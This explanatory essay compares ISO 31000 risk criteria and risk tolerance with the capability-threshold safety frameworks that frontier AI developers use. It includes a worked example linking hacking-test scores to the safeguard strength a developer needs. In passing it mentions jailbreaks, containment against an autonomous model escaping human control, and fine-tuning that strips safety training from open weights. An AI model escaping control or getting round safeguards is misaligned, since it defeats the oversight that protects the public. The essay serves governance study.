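# Adapting ISO 31000 risk criteria and risk tolerance to frontier AI

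## The ISO 31000 vocabulary and developers' capability thresholds

ISO 31000 is an international guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for managing any type of risk in any kind of organisation. Its users set risk criteria, which specify in advance how much risk they may take and how they will judge whether a risk matters. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, have mostly taken a different approach to severe risks. In published policies called safety frameworks, they tie particular safeguards to what a model can do. Once tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, such as a certain level of skill at hacking, the developer must add protections or hold the model back.

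Several researchers want to combine the two approaches. Under their proposals, a developer would first state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It would then name a risk owner with the authority to manage each risk, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is within that tolerance. Other researchers would keep basing decisions on capability thresholds, or judge a model's risk against its benefits and against what competitors have already released, or draw on safety engineering instead of general risk management. The dispute is hard to follow partly because people on different sides use some of the same words, especially "tolerance" and "threshold", to mean different things.

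### The ISO 31000 process

ISO published the second and current edition of ISO 31000 in February 2018. National bodies reissue it as their own standards, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2020) is an identical adoption. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so risk can include possible gains as well as losses.

An organisation begins by defining its scope, context and criteria. The scope covers which activity and decisions are under study, over what period, and what is left out. The context includes external factors such as laws and competitors, as well as the organisation's own structure, which can itself be a source of risk. To set its criteria, the organisation should state how much risk, and of what kinds, it is prepared to take in pursuit of its objectives, and decide how it will judge whether a risk is significant. This involves choosing how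 to define and measure consequences and likelihood, what period to consider, how to determine the level of risk, and how to account for several risks that combine or follow one another.

ISO 31000 does not specify an acceptable level of risk. An organisation's criteria should reflect its values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views. Two companies could therefore follow the guideline and arrive at very different limits. An organisation should set its criteria at the start of an assessment, then review them continually and amend them "if necessary". The organisation decides what makes an amendment necessary, which matters if a company finds that its newest product exceeds its own limits.

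The next step is risk identification, which means finding, recognising and describing risks, including those whose sources the organisation does not control. A developer about to release a model with strong hacking skills might list the risks that criminals will use it to break into banks, that thieves will copy the model, and that users will trust faulty security advice. ISO also asks organisations to consider the limits of their knowledge and the biases and assumptions of the people identifying the risks.

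In risk analysis, the organisation works out the nature of each risk and, where appropriate, its level, which combines the consequences with their likelihood. It also takes into account existing safeguards, how well they work, and how confident the analysts are. ISO uses "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and accepts qualitative methods, quantitative ones or a mixture. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. In such cases, it says, a combination of techniques generally gives more insight. This difficulty applies to frontier AI, where the worst outcomes that people worry about have no track record.

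Risk evaluation compares the results of the analysis with the criteria. The organisation may then decide to do nothing further, keep its existing controls, study the risk more closely, consider treatment, or reconsider its objectives.

Risk treatment can mean abandoning the activity, buying insurance or knowingly keeping the risk, among other measures. ISO describes treatment as a loop in which the organisation chooses a treatment, carries it out, checks whether it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats the risk again if it is not. A treatment plan should give the reasons for the choice, the people accountable for approving it and carrying it out, the resources, the performance measures and the dates. If no treatment exists, or none changes the risk enough, the Standards Malaysia text directs the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. ISO includes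 abandoning the activity as an option but does not automatically require it when the organisation fails to bring the risk within the limit.

At every stage, the organisation monitors and reviews the process and consults the people a decision affects, both inside and outside the organisation. It records and reports the outcomes so that managers and oversight bodies can act on them. ISO lists the stages in order but expects organisations to move back and forth between them as they learn more.

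ISO's *Risk management* (2018) is voluntary guidance on good practice, unless a regulator makes a national edition compulsory. Organisations cannot be certified to it, although auditors may use it as a benchmark. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. According to the project record, the draft third edition was still with its committee in 2026, and the comment period closed on 1 March. Further rounds of balloting normally follow that stage, and ISO does not appear to have published the new edition by December 2026.

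ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023) applies the ISO 31000 process to risks specific to AI, for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use it. Both standards are guidance, which each organisation can adapt to its own circumstances.

### Criteria, owners, treatment and tolerance

ISO defines only eight terms in the guideline itself and leaves the rest to a companion vocabulary, ISO 31073:2022, whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. Five of its entries recur throughout the debate on frontier AI:

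- Risk criteria are the terms of reference against which an organisation evaluates the significance of a risk. It can take them from laws, standards or its own policies.
- A risk owner is a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. ISO 31000 is a little narrower and speaks of individuals, which would rule out naming a committee.
- Risk treatment is the process of modifying risk. It can create new risks along the way.
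- Residual risk is what remains after treatment, and it can include risks that nobody has identified.
- Risk tolerance is the readiness of an organisation, or of another interested party, to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives.

The last entry is the most likely to mislead, because readiness is an attitude, and an organisation can have it without writing down a figure. The closest term to a quantity in the vocabulary is a separate one, risk appetite, which means the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain, though this need not be a number either.

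Writers on frontier AI usually mean something stricter by tolerance: a ceiling that a developer commits not to exceed, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Some call this a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This fixes a severity and limits the change in probability, but a developer would still have to fill in both figures, choose a period, and say what the increase is measured against. ISO 31000 allows such a criterion, since it asks organisations to decide how they will measure likelihood and consequences, but a scale from "low" to "high" would also satisfy it.

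The ISO definition is broader than the AI usage in one respect, because it includes the risk tolerance of interested parties, which ISO defines as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe themselves affected. Customers of a bank that a criminal might attack using an AI model are interested parties, and their readiness to bear the risk may differ greatly from the developer's.

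### How a capability threshold works

In a safety framework, the developer picks an area in which a very capable model could contribute to severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes an ability that would make the harm markedly more likely or worse. It then tests its models for that ability as they improve. The next steps are much the same across companies, judging by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models. As a model approaches this capability threshold, the developer strengthens security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. It also adds safeguards against misuse of the deployed product. For more worrying capabilities, the developer commits to securing the weights against more sophisticated thieves. If these measures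 are not enough to manage the risk, the frameworks provide for halting deployment or further development.

OpenAI's framework has two such levels, High and Critical. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a model at the High level has capabilities that increase the danger of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical level opens up qualitatively new ones. OpenAI describes the thresholds for each area in words, by what a system might help someone do or might do on its own. Reaching a threshold triggers additional safeguards or a bar on deployment. The developer needs to establish whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguards are in place, but does not need to estimate how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do.

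Google's 2025 testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, now several model generations old, illustrates this mechanism. One of Google's thresholds was significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google also set a lower early-warning alert to leave time to prepare. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* recounts that when Google released a preview of the model in March of that year, it reported that performance on cyberattack tasks had improved enough to pass the alert. The article calls these limits "risk thresholds", a common mistake, since Google had measured the model's capability. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack is relevant to risk, and it is a more exact description than many frameworks contain, but turning it into a probability of harm would require knowing how many criminals would take advantage, which targets they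 would choose, and how well those targets could defend themselves.

Some thresholds are much vaguer than Google's. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that Anthropic had acknowledged being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept a list of particular capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations. Publishing the list could help weapon-makers, but keeping it secret means that outsiders cannot tell where the threshold is or whether a model has crossed it.

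### The Seoul commitments

Governments and developers brought the language of tolerable risk into frontier AI safety practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The central pledge was to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies may define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other relevant factors.

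So a signatory can keep its promise to say which risks are intolerable either by describing what a model can do or by stating a probability and a severity, as advocates of explicit tolerance would like. Most safety frameworks describe capabilities.

The Seoul pledge is firmer than ISO 31000 on risks that cannot be adequately reduced. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. An organisation following ISO 31000 may instead record an untreatable risk and keep monitoring it. The companies also agreed to set up internal accountability and governance arrangements and give them sufficient resources. This resembles ISO's provisions on roles and authority, but the pledge does not require a named owner for each risk.

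Most parts of a safety framework have a counterpart in the ISO process. The capability threshold serves as a risk criterion, testing the model is part of risk analysis, safeguards are treatment, and a halt is the form of treatment that ISO calls avoiding the risk. The hardest stage to match is deciding, after treatment, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that promises to stop if its safeguards are insufficient has promised to make a judgement of this kind, but it can't determine from a description of the model's abilities how much remaining risk is too much.

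Suppose two developers each have a model past the same hacking threshold, and each has installed the required filter, which blocks 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with the first model and 100,000 with the second, which is cheaper and has many more users. Ten attempts a year get past the first filter and 1,000 get past the second. The losses could differ by more than a hundredfold if the second model's users also go after richer targets. Both developers have recognised the threshold and put the required safeguards in place, and their frameworks may require nothing more. That leaves open how much risk remains in each case and whether it is more than anyone agreed to accept.

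## The case for setting an explicit risk tolerance first

In September 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies, from which today's safety frameworks descend. Under such a policy, a developer specifies how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve (METR, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, 2023).

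A month later Siméon Campos (simeon_c on the Effective Altruism Forum) replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Campos had worked on AI standards in European and international standards bodies for about ten months, and had spent four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. He agreed with METR that companies should have to meet safety requirements before continuing, and that they should test their models' capabilities rigorously. But he thought METR had left out the step on which the others depend. He argued that a company should decide how likely and how severe a harm it will accept before it chooses its tests and safeguards.

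Campos argued that managing a risk means showing that it is below an acceptable level, so a developer's ignorance counts against the developer. Engineers can show that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe because they know how plants work and fail. Campos wrote that nobody could do the same for GPT-5, which had not yet been released. Compared with METR, he gave capability tests the smaller role of monitoring whether an earlier risk assessment still holds.

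Campos's main objection was that the policies left their limits too vague to check. Anthropic's first policy described models in its ASL-3 category, which were close to being catastrophically dangerous, as "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by themselves. Campos pointed out that this could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and he considered even 1 in 100 alarmingly high. If the unlikely event then happened, outsiders could not tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. He made a similar point about one of METR's sample limits, under which a model would be too dangerous if it let most people with a life sciences degree match specialists with PhDs at developing a bioweapon. He argued that without a stated level of acceptable risk, there is no way to tell whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of them could.

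Campos also criticised the policies for starting from a short list of feared capabilities without systematically searching for others. He noted that nuclear accidents have tended to surprise engineers, and that those at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible. Finally, he attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company exceed its limits if it believes that less careful competitors would otherwise get ahead. METR offered this exception as an option, and Anthropic adopted a weaker form of it. Campos expected it to destroy the commitment, because every developer thinks of itself as careful.

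He had little evidence about the size of the risk. He had informally asked an unstated number of forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew, and they put the annual probability of an ASL-3 model causing human extinction at several percent, and up to 5%. To remedy this, he proposed a panel, selected by an independent body and with published methods, to estimate how likely such a model was to be stolen, misused or involved in a catastrophic accident.

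Campos used ISO 31000 as his standard of comparison, but it supports his argument less than he suggested. He wrote that the ISO process ensures that safeguards bring risk below an acceptable level. But the treatment options in the ISO passage he reproduced beside that claim include keeping a risk by informed decision and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. A company that raced ahead of careless rivals could describe its decision in those terms and still be following the guideline. Campos valued the ISO standards for their basic steps and principles, but he called them insufficient and reported that risk managers in fields such as medical devices consider them extremely weak. He took his example of a numerical limit from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to limit expected core damage to once in 10,000 years.

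Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he also thought the existing policies were insufficient, and that the real disagreement was about politics. He expected that putting responsible scaling policies into law would make better regulation easier to pass later, since AI's growing economic impact would keep creating new opportunities to pass it. Campos feared that dangerous models would arrive before governments could revise a weak first version. METR had said from the start that it expected voluntary commitments to be inadequate. On the narrower question of vague limits, *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's policy from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also includes verifiable risk thresholds among its main recommendations.

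### From a tolerance to measurable limits

In February 2025, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues offered a constructive alternative in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets out a full procedure for developers. Nearly all of them worked at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates companies' risk management.

They define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set it, but as none had done so, they ask developers to write down their own figure after consulting the public. They argue that developers already have some kind of tolerance. A company that releases a model behind filters has accepted whatever risk gets past them, whether or not it has tried to estimate it. If nobody writes the figure down, outsiders can't object to it, and it can rise with each new model.

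Campos and colleagues would prefer to state the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Their template, less than an X% chance a year of $Y million in economic damage, is a different rule. A cap on the product would treat a 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 50% chance of losing $10 million alike, because both have an expected loss of $5 million. The template limits the probability of one size of loss, and on its own does little about larger ones. A developer could satisfy a limit of "under 1% a year for losses of $500 million or more" while running a 0.9% chance of losing $5 billion. The developer would also need limits for larger losses, or a cap on the expected loss.

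Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a scenario described in words and given a numerical probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer next has to identify the risks that the tolerance will apply to. It starts with published lists of risks, and may leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. It also carries out open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. They might find, for example, that a model with a very long context window can help with biological weapons by using documents that a user supplies, even if the model learned nothing dangerous in training.

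For each serious risk, the developer builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. Campos and colleagues borrow two techniques from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with the final failure and works backwards through its possible causes. Experts then estimate the probability or size of each step, using measurements where they exist. For example, they might be asked which hacking task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. A set of such tasks would form a benchmark whose scores could be related to real-world risk.

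The developer uses the risk model to derive limits for two kinds of measurable signal. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the risk, such as a score on that benchmark. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of misuse attempts they block. The limits are paired, so if a KRI reaches a certain value, the matching KCI must reach a certain value too.

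Existing capability thresholds are one type of key risk indicator (KRI) threshold in this scheme, and Campos and colleagues expect them to be the most important type. Developers would also track external signals, such as growing criminal use of language models. In daily use the scheme would look much like a current safety framework, with a test result triggering a safeguard, but a developer would have to calculate how strong the safeguard must be from the amount of risk it had agreed to accept.

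Once a developer has fixed any two of the risk tolerance, the key risk indicator (KRI) threshold and the key control indicator (KCI) threshold, the risk model determines the third. A company with a firm tolerance and a very capable model can calculate how good its safeguards must be. If its safeguards are already as good as it can make them, it can use the same tolerance to calculate how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues think developers will usually be in the second position, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. A company that has already settled on both its model and its safeguards has thereby chosen a tolerance, which it can calculate and publish.

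The paper's only illustration is labelled fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, then security level 3 "is required to keep the risk" of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The security level comes from a RAND scale for protecting model weights, on which level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, but not the most capable states. The example therefore covers criminals who steal the model, and a developer would need a separate KCI for those who pay to use it.

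### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer will accept at most a 1% chance a year that criminals use its model in a cyberattack costing $500 million or more. In its risk model, the developer assumes 20 serious attempts a year. Experts judge that once a model scores 50 points on a particular hacking test, each attempt made with its help has a 2% chance of success. At that score, without safeguards, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

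Let *n* be the number of attempts, *p* the chance that each succeeds with the model's help, *s* the share that the safeguards stop, and *T* the tolerance. If the attempts are independent and a stopped attempt always fails, the developer needs:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))^*n* ≤ *T*

With these figures, the safeguards must stop about 97.5% of attempts. Twenty attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, give an average of 0.4 successes a year. The safeguards have to reduce that to about 0.01, so only one attempt in 40 may get through.

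Suppose the next model scores 70 points, and the experts raise the chance of success to 5%. The safeguards must now stop about 99% of attempts instead of 97.5%, so they can let through only about one attempt in 100 instead of one in 40. The developer now has two pairs of limits: a score of 50 points requires safeguards that stop 97.5% of attempts, and a score of 70 requires 99%.

| Attempts a year | Chance of success with the model's help | Annual tolerance | Share that safeguards must stop |
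|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 1% | 99% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 98.7% |
| 200 | 2% | 1% | 99.75% |

The same equation can also be used to find the capability limit for given safeguards, or the risk of a given release. If the best available safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, the developer stays within its 1% tolerance only while the chance of success is about 0.5% or lower, so it would have to stop well before 50 points. If it releases the 70-point model with safeguards that stop 97.5% of attempts, it accepts a risk of about 2.5% a year.

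Only the number of attempts changes between the first and last rows of the table, and a capability threshold would not reflect that change. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor external indicators after release and to update the limits when the risk model proves too optimistic.

To be 95% confident that safeguards meet a target of letting through no more than one attempt in 100, a tester would need to see them block about 300 attempts in a row. That result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

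### Sharing a risk budget

A developer has many risks to fit within its tolerance. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the tolerance as a budget to be divided among different capabilities. A company that wants its model to excel at programming might allot a large share to the risk of cyberattacks and keep the model's biology capabilities weak. Experts would advise on the division, considering the expected benefits of each capability and the company's priorities.

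In the example above, a developer that reserved half of its 1% for other risks would have 0.5% left for cyberattacks. Its safeguards would then have to stop 98.7% of attempts, even though the model and the criminals had not changed.

Small probabilities roughly add up, so combining risks is simple when they all involve the same kind of loss. It is harder when the losses differ. Campos and colleagues expect developers to measure cyber risks in economic damage and biological risks in casualties. To cover both with one risk budget, a company would have to decide how many dollars of damage count as much as a death. It could avoid this by keeping separate budgets, but then it couldn't move risk from one to the other.

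### Treatment and the halt rule

Once a developer has set its limits, it chooses measures to meet them. Campos and colleagues divide these measures into three groups, each with its own KCIs.

Containment means controlling access to the model. It includes securing the weights and, for a model that acts autonomously, measures to keep it from escaping human control. A developer without a continuous measure of security can use levels such as RAND's, and outside auditors should check which level the developer meets.

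Deployment measures reduce the danger from people's use of the model. They include filters on inputs and outputs, further training to make the model refuse harmful requests, and checks on customers' identities. A suitable key control indicator (KCI) might be the model's score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, or the number of successful jailbreaks each month.

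When a model is so capable that tests can no longer show it to be harmless, the developer needs assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that the model will not cause harm even though it could. One possible key control indicator (KCI) for these processes is the percentage of the model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given standard. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that, as of early 2025, no assurance process could provide strong guarantees for a large language model. They ask developers for a credible plan to create one, with its main assumptions stated.

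Under Campos and colleagues' proposal, a developer that can't reach a required KCI threshold must halt development until its controls are good enough. ISO 31000 has no such rule. The proposal is closer here to METR's, which also covers whether a developer is prepared to pause. But under METR's approach, a company stops when it judges its protections inadequate for a dangerous capability, whereas Campos and colleagues want the trigger to be a number the company worked out before it had a finished model to sell.

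For this reason they place most of the work in the planning phase, before the final training run. At that stage the developer sets its tolerance, builds its risk models and derives its thresholds. It also uses scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more computing power and data, to estimate which thresholds the model will cross. Some security measures take a long time to install, so it helps to know early that they will be needed. Only open-ended red teaming and the measurement of KRIs have to wait until the model exists.

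Those measurements start during training, because a model could escape human control before anyone deploys it. They continue after release, because new tools and prompting methods can make an existing model more capable. Testers should try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as real attackers would, so that their results are upper estimates. Independent third parties should review the tests and be able to run their own.

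### The risk register

Developers would keep all of this in a risk register, a continuously updated document that every employee could consult. Campos and colleagues suggest six entries for each risk:

- the risk owner;
- the risk level before and after mitigation, for the company's riskiest model;
- the KRIs that the company is tracking;
- the state of the safeguards, with their KCIs and their effect on the risk;
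- the mapping between them, meaning which KCI each KRI level requires and how much residual risk the company then expects;
- an action plan for the short and medium term, with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

In the worked example, the mapping would state that 50 points requires safeguards that stop 97.5% of attempts, leaving a 1% annual risk. An auditor could compare this with the latest test results to see whether the company was keeping to its own limits.

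The register's second entry gives the risk level only for the riskiest model, but the tolerance covers total risk. A company with three models, each carrying a 0.9% annual risk of the same type of attack, could record 0.9% against a limit of 1% while its combined risk was about 2.7%. The register would need another line for the total.

### Where the parts come from

The framework follows much the same sequence as ISO 31000, from criteria through identification, analysis and evaluation to treatment and monitoring, though Campos and colleagues did not take it directly from the guideline and do not cite it. They cite a 2005 review by Tzvi Raz and David Hillson, which found five steps common to risk management standards and was published four years before the first edition of ISO 31000. They also draw on the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology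 (NIST), and follow it in making governance a separate component. They use ISO 31000's companion standard on assessment techniques and mention the two AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, as possible sources.

Most of the governance comes from corporate risk management. Campos and colleagues base the named risk owners, the senior risk committee and the rules for escalating problems on guidance from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which many large companies use. They add a board committee, independent auditors and a chief risk officer who advises and challenges the risk owners. Listed companies and banks often have these too.

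The framework takes its quantitative parts from nuclear power and aviation. Both industries use event trees and fault trees, and the framework cites US nuclear safety goals as a precedent for a numerical tolerance. Its clearest example of a regulator setting the limit is in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or roughly once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

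The if-then pairing comes from AI policy. Campos and colleagues credit it to Holden Karnofsky's 2024 work on if-then commitments, which describes the logic developers already use in their safety frameworks. So the proposal keeps the mechanism that Campos criticised in 2023 and adds a way to justify its numbers.

### The Shanghai–Concordia framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework that also combines risk management with capability testing. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The term "yellow line" comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which used it for a capability threshold that would extend policies like Anthropic's.

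A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on further development or release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives a biological example of a red line, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The tests for it include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. In the scheme of Campos and colleagues, a risk model would connect test scores to the red line by estimating how much an AI model with a given score lowers the barriers, and how many more attacks would follow.

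The laboratory applied version 1.0 to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found that none crossed a red line. In a paper with the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that February for version 1.5, an incremental update. The partners released version 2.0 in July 2026.

In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI adapted version 2.0 for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, risk is broadly acceptable, so a developer may release the weights with standard precautions. In the yellow zone, risk is tolerable only with mitigation, such as giving vetted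 researchers access first. In the red zone, risk is unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

As in the SaferAI proposal, developers reduce risk until it is acceptable and assess what remains, but Tse and colleagues attach no probability to the boundaries. They ask developers to reach a "holistic judgment" based on where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the combined danger exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences but not in another. This approach accounts for differences that a capability threshold misses, but it makes the decision difficult to check. Tse and colleagues accept that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model.

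Open-weight models are a good test of the three-way relation. After release, a developer can no longer filter requests, check customers or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the safeguards built into the weights. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The deployment KCI may therefore fall close to zero, in which case the developer must accept more risk or release a less capable model. In the worked example, a 1% tolerance with no safeguards would allow each attempt only about a 0.05% chance of success. Tse and colleagues don't do this calculation, but they similarly recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models and tests of what a skilled attacker could extract from them.

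They also warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, even when each one looks acceptable. A numerical risk budget covering all of a developer's models would help the developer notice this, if the estimates were good enough to add together.

### What current methods cannot show

Campos and colleagues admit in their conclusion that present methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that KCI thresholds keep a developer's risk below its tolerance. In a footnote to their Cybench example, they also say that linking capabilities to risks in this way remains difficult. Researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how AI could cause harm in the real world, which is what the risk models are supposed to describe.

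The worked example shows how much can depend on one poor estimate. Suppose the developer believes that each attempt has a 2% chance of success, but the true figure is 10%. It installs safeguards that stop 97.5% of attempts, as its calculation requires, and records a residual risk of 1% a year. The actual risk is nearly 5%, but the halt rule does not apply because every KCI is at its target.

In 2023 Campos wrote that "we don't know" is a failure in risk management. Applied strictly, that principle would require developers to stop whenever they could not prove they were within their risk tolerance. With present methods, that could mean stopping at the first serious threshold. Campos and colleagues propose a less strict rule, which requires a halt when a developer misses a key control indicator (KCI) target. They present an explicit tolerance as a pragmatic step until regulators act and the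 methods improve.

They argue that taking that step now would make risk management more transparent and rigorous, even if the first estimates are inaccurate. If a developer records the 2% figure, security experts have a specific number to dispute, and once they have corrected it to 10%, anyone can calculate that the safeguards should stop 99.5% of attempts. This only works if the developer publishes the figure, or at least shows it to people who are free to disagree.

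## The case for deciding by capability thresholds

A limit on risk is only as useful as the risk estimate a developer compares with it. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI agree with Campos that developers should write down how much risk they will accept, but for this reason they would not yet have developers base release decisions on that limit. In 2024, they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then make decisions mainly by the latter.

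### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues compare limits that a company or regulator could set on training compute, capability or risk. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. But compute is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

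Capabilities are closer to the harm, but capability tests, unlike risk thresholds, don't account for attackers or society's defences. The British nuclear industry uses risk thresholds. It treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the ideal way to decide when a company needs more safeguards, but are too immature to rely on.

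A company can use a risk threshold directly or indirectly. Direct use is the norm in other industries and follows the ISO 31000 process, with a new risk estimate for each major decision. With indirect use, the company works out a general rule in advance and applies it to each decision. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they consult their safety goals before imposing new requirements on power plants. An AI developer would use risk models of a few important scenarios to derive capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards from its risk threshold. Its staff would then test each model's capabilities, without estimating the risk again for every release.

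Koessler and colleagues' derivation is much like the one Campos and colleagues proposed a few months later, but the result is less binding. In the invented example above, a 1% tolerance led to a rule that a model scoring 50 points needs safeguards that stop 97.5% of attempts. Campos and colleagues would hold the developer to that rule. Koessler and colleagues would weigh it alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection. Under their approach, a developer that distrusted its estimate could set the threshold at 40 points instead. It could also keep a threshold that was too lax according to its estimates, if the capability had substantial benefits or it had good reason to think the estimates unreliable. Allowing a lax threshold is a large concession, because a company that wants to release a product can usually find reasons to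 doubt an estimate based on expert guesses.

Koessler and colleagues would also use risk thresholds directly, in a secondary role, in case a capability threshold is badly set or becomes outdated. Exceeding the risk threshold need not block the release. It could instead oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to test more thoroughly.

### Five arguments for risk thresholds and four against

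The main argument for defining risk thresholds at all is that they concern harm to society, whereas a company can set the wrong compute or capability limit and restrict harmless models. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. They point out that this can make capability thresholds too strict, because other factors, such as attackers' lack of access to the model, may prevent the harm.

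Risk thresholds could also make a company more consistent. Without them, it might unknowingly set its hacking threshold at a level that carries a 5% annual chance of disaster and its biology threshold at one that carries 0.1%. Expressing both risks in the same units would help it put its safety effort where it is most needed. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would achieve this. A threshold adds an obligation to act on the estimates. Because the company sets it in advance, managers with a finished model also find it harder to decide that whatever risk they have found is acceptable.

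Their fifth argument, addressed to regulators, is that a rule prescribing particular safeguards may soon be out of date, while a limit on risk leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. But with a risk limit, the regulator has to check the companies' risk estimates and may have to produce its own.

Koessler and colleagues' first objection is that the risks are hard to estimate. There is little data on past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers and weaknesses in infrastructure.

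Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose makers can't foresee every use and shouldn't answer for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts have long dealt with this by requiring more than causation for liability. A regulator could similarly confine a risk threshold to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no company further down the supply chain could be held liable.

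Risk thresholds may also tempt companies to underestimate risk. Fixing the threshold in advance protects it from wishful thinking, but companies can still lower their estimates to meet it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about each stage of an attack. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the material and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that no single assessor could control the overall estimate. The remaining objection is that choosing an acceptable level of risk involves difficult value judgements. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

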